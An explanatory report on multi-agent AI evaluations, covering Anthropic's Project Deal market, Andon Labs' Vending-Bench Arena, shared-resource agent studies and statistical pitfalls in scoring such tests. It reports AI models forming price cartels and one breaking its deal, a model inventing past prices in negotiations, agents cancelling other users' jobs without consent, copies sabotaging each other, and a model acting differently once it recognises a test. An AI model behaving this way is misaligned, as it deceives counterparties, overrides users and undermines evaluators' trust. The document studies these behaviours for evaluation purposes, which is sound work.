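Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

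The raw averages exaggerate the gap. Opus sold to Haiku at an average price of $24.18 and to Opus at $18.63, a difference of $5.55. For the same item, a Haiku buyer paid only $2.45 more than an Opus buyer, so more than half of the difference must come from something else, such as which items were sold.

Participants hardly noticed the disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. By contrast, assertive agents got better terms in the competition Vaccaro and colleagues ran. Project Deal may understate how much instructions matter in business, because the stakes were low and everyone was trading with coworkers.

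### Competing vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, different models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), so they can form explicit cartels.

Such cartels have formed in several rounds. Futurism reported one involving Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were all paying $1.50 per drink when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing a TechCrunch article). The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller.

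Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded in four Arena games played in September. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still invented past prices when it negotiated with suppliers, so it was not honest in general.

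| | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

These Arena games show that agents from different developers can form cartels when they can communicate. No model played against its own copies, so the games don't show whether copies would collude more.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each person

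People increasingly use agents to manage things they share with others, such as a group food order or a code repository. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 simulated scenarios to compare a single agent serving every user with separate agents for each user that could message each other.

The next table shows their results for two Claude models. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the maximum possible. The third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

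| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, a group order or booking, the single agent honored a user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

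The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, especially in larger groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the user's request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it committed. GPT and Qwen agents also canceled or shrank another user's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

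Anthropic found a similar gap when it spread the facts needed for a decision across four copies of a model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for groups running other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

These comparisons measure the performance lost by dividing work among agents. They don't isolate the effect of using identical agents, because the single agent ran the same model as the team and no team combined different models. Still, they show that sharing a model doesn't make agents coordinate well once each has its own user and its own information.

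Project Deal may have gone more smoothly because a sale needs only two agents to agree, while a shared budget requires each agent to account for all the others. The project had no single agent for comparison, and one that knew what all 69 people wanted might have found better trades.

The right instructions can close the gap between a team and a single agent. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent when its agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The single agent succeeded 84.3 percent of the time, but it did not get the new instructions. No such fix worked everywhere, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents that meet in a shared workspace may have no leader or common instructions.

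### What deployment changes

Deployed agents often have different instructions, histories, costs and owners, and any of these differences can make them behave less uniformly than copies in a laboratory.

Conflicting instructions can turn copies against each other. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. Mythos 5 copies reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

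Copies that start with identical instructions can also come to behave differently as they work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaws.

Sellers that follow the same rule can still set different prices if their costs differ. Suppose two copies each add 50 percent to their costs. If both pay $1.00 per unit, both charge $1.50. If one pays $1.20 instead, it charges $1.80, and neither can match the other's price without changing its margin.

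Owners can also intervene. Lee's GPT sellers kept charging prices that hurt their own profits for most of a 200-round run, and a real firm might have replaced them. But an owner has to notice the problem first, and in Project Deal most people with the weaker agent did not notice.

Deployment can also keep agents alike or make them more alike, because many firms may license one popular model, keep its default settings and feed it the same market news. Flint and colleagues found that the effect of interaction doesn't change linearly with group size, so results from four agents can't simply be extrapolated to four thousand.

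A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Andon Labs' vending simulation and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts. An agent that suspects every event is staged may be more cautious than it would be in a real shop.

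*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Andon Labs had three recent models each run five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money, and the model with the smallest losses, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales. Three days is too short to judge a business, but these losses show that the simulated balances shouldn't be read as forecasts of real profits.

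### Why fifty rounds can count as one

Hundreds of rounds of a game between copies of the same model can provide very little independent evidence for an evaluation score, because each round tends to repeat the one before.

Suppose a researcher averages *n* rounds, each with variance σ², and any two rounds have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

If the rounds were independent, it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent rounds that would give an equally precise average:

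effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With 50 rounds and a correlation of 0.9, this is 50/45.1, or about 1.1.

| Correlation between rounds | What 50 rounds are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 |

Running the game for longer barely helps, since the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*r*. The correlation of 0.9 is only an example, but it is plausible for copies that settle on a price and keep it. Most of Lee's all-DeepSeek markets, for instance, ended either near the competitive level or clearly above it. From the last 50 rounds of one such market, a reader can learn which outcome it reached, but almost nothing about how often DeepSeek sellers reach the other.

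The formula assumes that every pair of rounds is equally correlated. If the correlation is instead 0.9 between neighboring rounds and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, 50 rounds are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones, which is more than the formula gives.

Adding new runs improves an estimate much more than adding rounds to existing runs. Twenty independent runs of 50 rounds, with a correlation of 0.9 between rounds in the same run, give about as much information as 22 independent observations. A researcher who treated all 1,000 rounds as independent would report a margin of error nearly seven times too small.

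### How agreement can pass for skill

When a model negotiates with copies of itself, a high agreement rate may show only that it gives in easily, not that it negotiates well. Suppose Model P accepts any first offer that doesn't leave it worse off than no deal, while Model H always demands 90 percent of the surplus and refuses anything less.

| | Agreement with a copy | Average share with a copy | Share against the other model |
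|---|---|---|---|
| **Model P** | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| **Model H** | 0% | 0% | 90% |

P looks like an excellent negotiator and H looks hopeless when each is tested only against copies of itself. When they negotiate with each other, H gets nine times as much as P. Neither is skilled, because P never defends its interests and H can't make a deal with any agent that defends its own.

The same problem affects real models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, copies of the same model nearly always reached a deal, but copies of GPT-4o mini often agreed to deals that one side should have refused. In Project Deal, only the runs that mixed Opus and Haiku could reveal the difference in their bargaining strength.

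### Checks for a report of results

A report should give results from single-model and mixed games separately. GPT-5-mini's werewolves, for example, won far more often against other models than against copies of the same model, and an average of the two win rates would describe neither case. Readers also need to know when a score comes from a model working alone. Vending Times gave $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in an article about the competition between models, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists the same figure as its solo score.

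Experiments should vary the wording of the prompt, the names of the actions and their order. A hundred runs with one prompt can measure a model's behavior under that prompt precisely without showing how it behaves under another. Llama 8B, for example, almost never cooperated under one description of the prisoner's dilemma and usually did under another. An analysis that supports a claim about the model in general therefore also has to treat each prompt as one observation. Paliskara and colleagues state that their margins of error apply only to the scenarios they tested.

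To claim that a result is unusual, researchers need human controls who play the same game under the same rules, not just an estimate of how people would do. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites roughly $63,000 for a strong human strategy, but that figure is Andon Labs' own estimate, not the result of people running the simulated machine. Researchers also have to measure both groups in the same way, because conflicting counts of turns made the house negotiations hard to compare.

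Finally, the unit of analysis should be the run, not the round or the agent. Project Deal is a reasonable example to follow, because Anthropic repeated each type of market and adjusted its statistics to account for one person's deals being related. By this standard, some impressive scores are weak evidence. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games in September, but if the three models had been equally good, there would still have been a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three games. Its much higher solo score is better evidence of its ability.

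A few runs can be enough to show a difference between models if the difference is large. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. If the two were equally prone to collude and six of the ten games had a cartel, the chance that all six would be Opus 5's is 1 in 210. But the two models also faced different opponents. In July, Opus 5 played against a GPT-5.6 Sol that itself proposed price-fixing. Andon Labs could find out how much of the change comes from Claude by running Opus 5.5 against Opus 5's earlier opponents.
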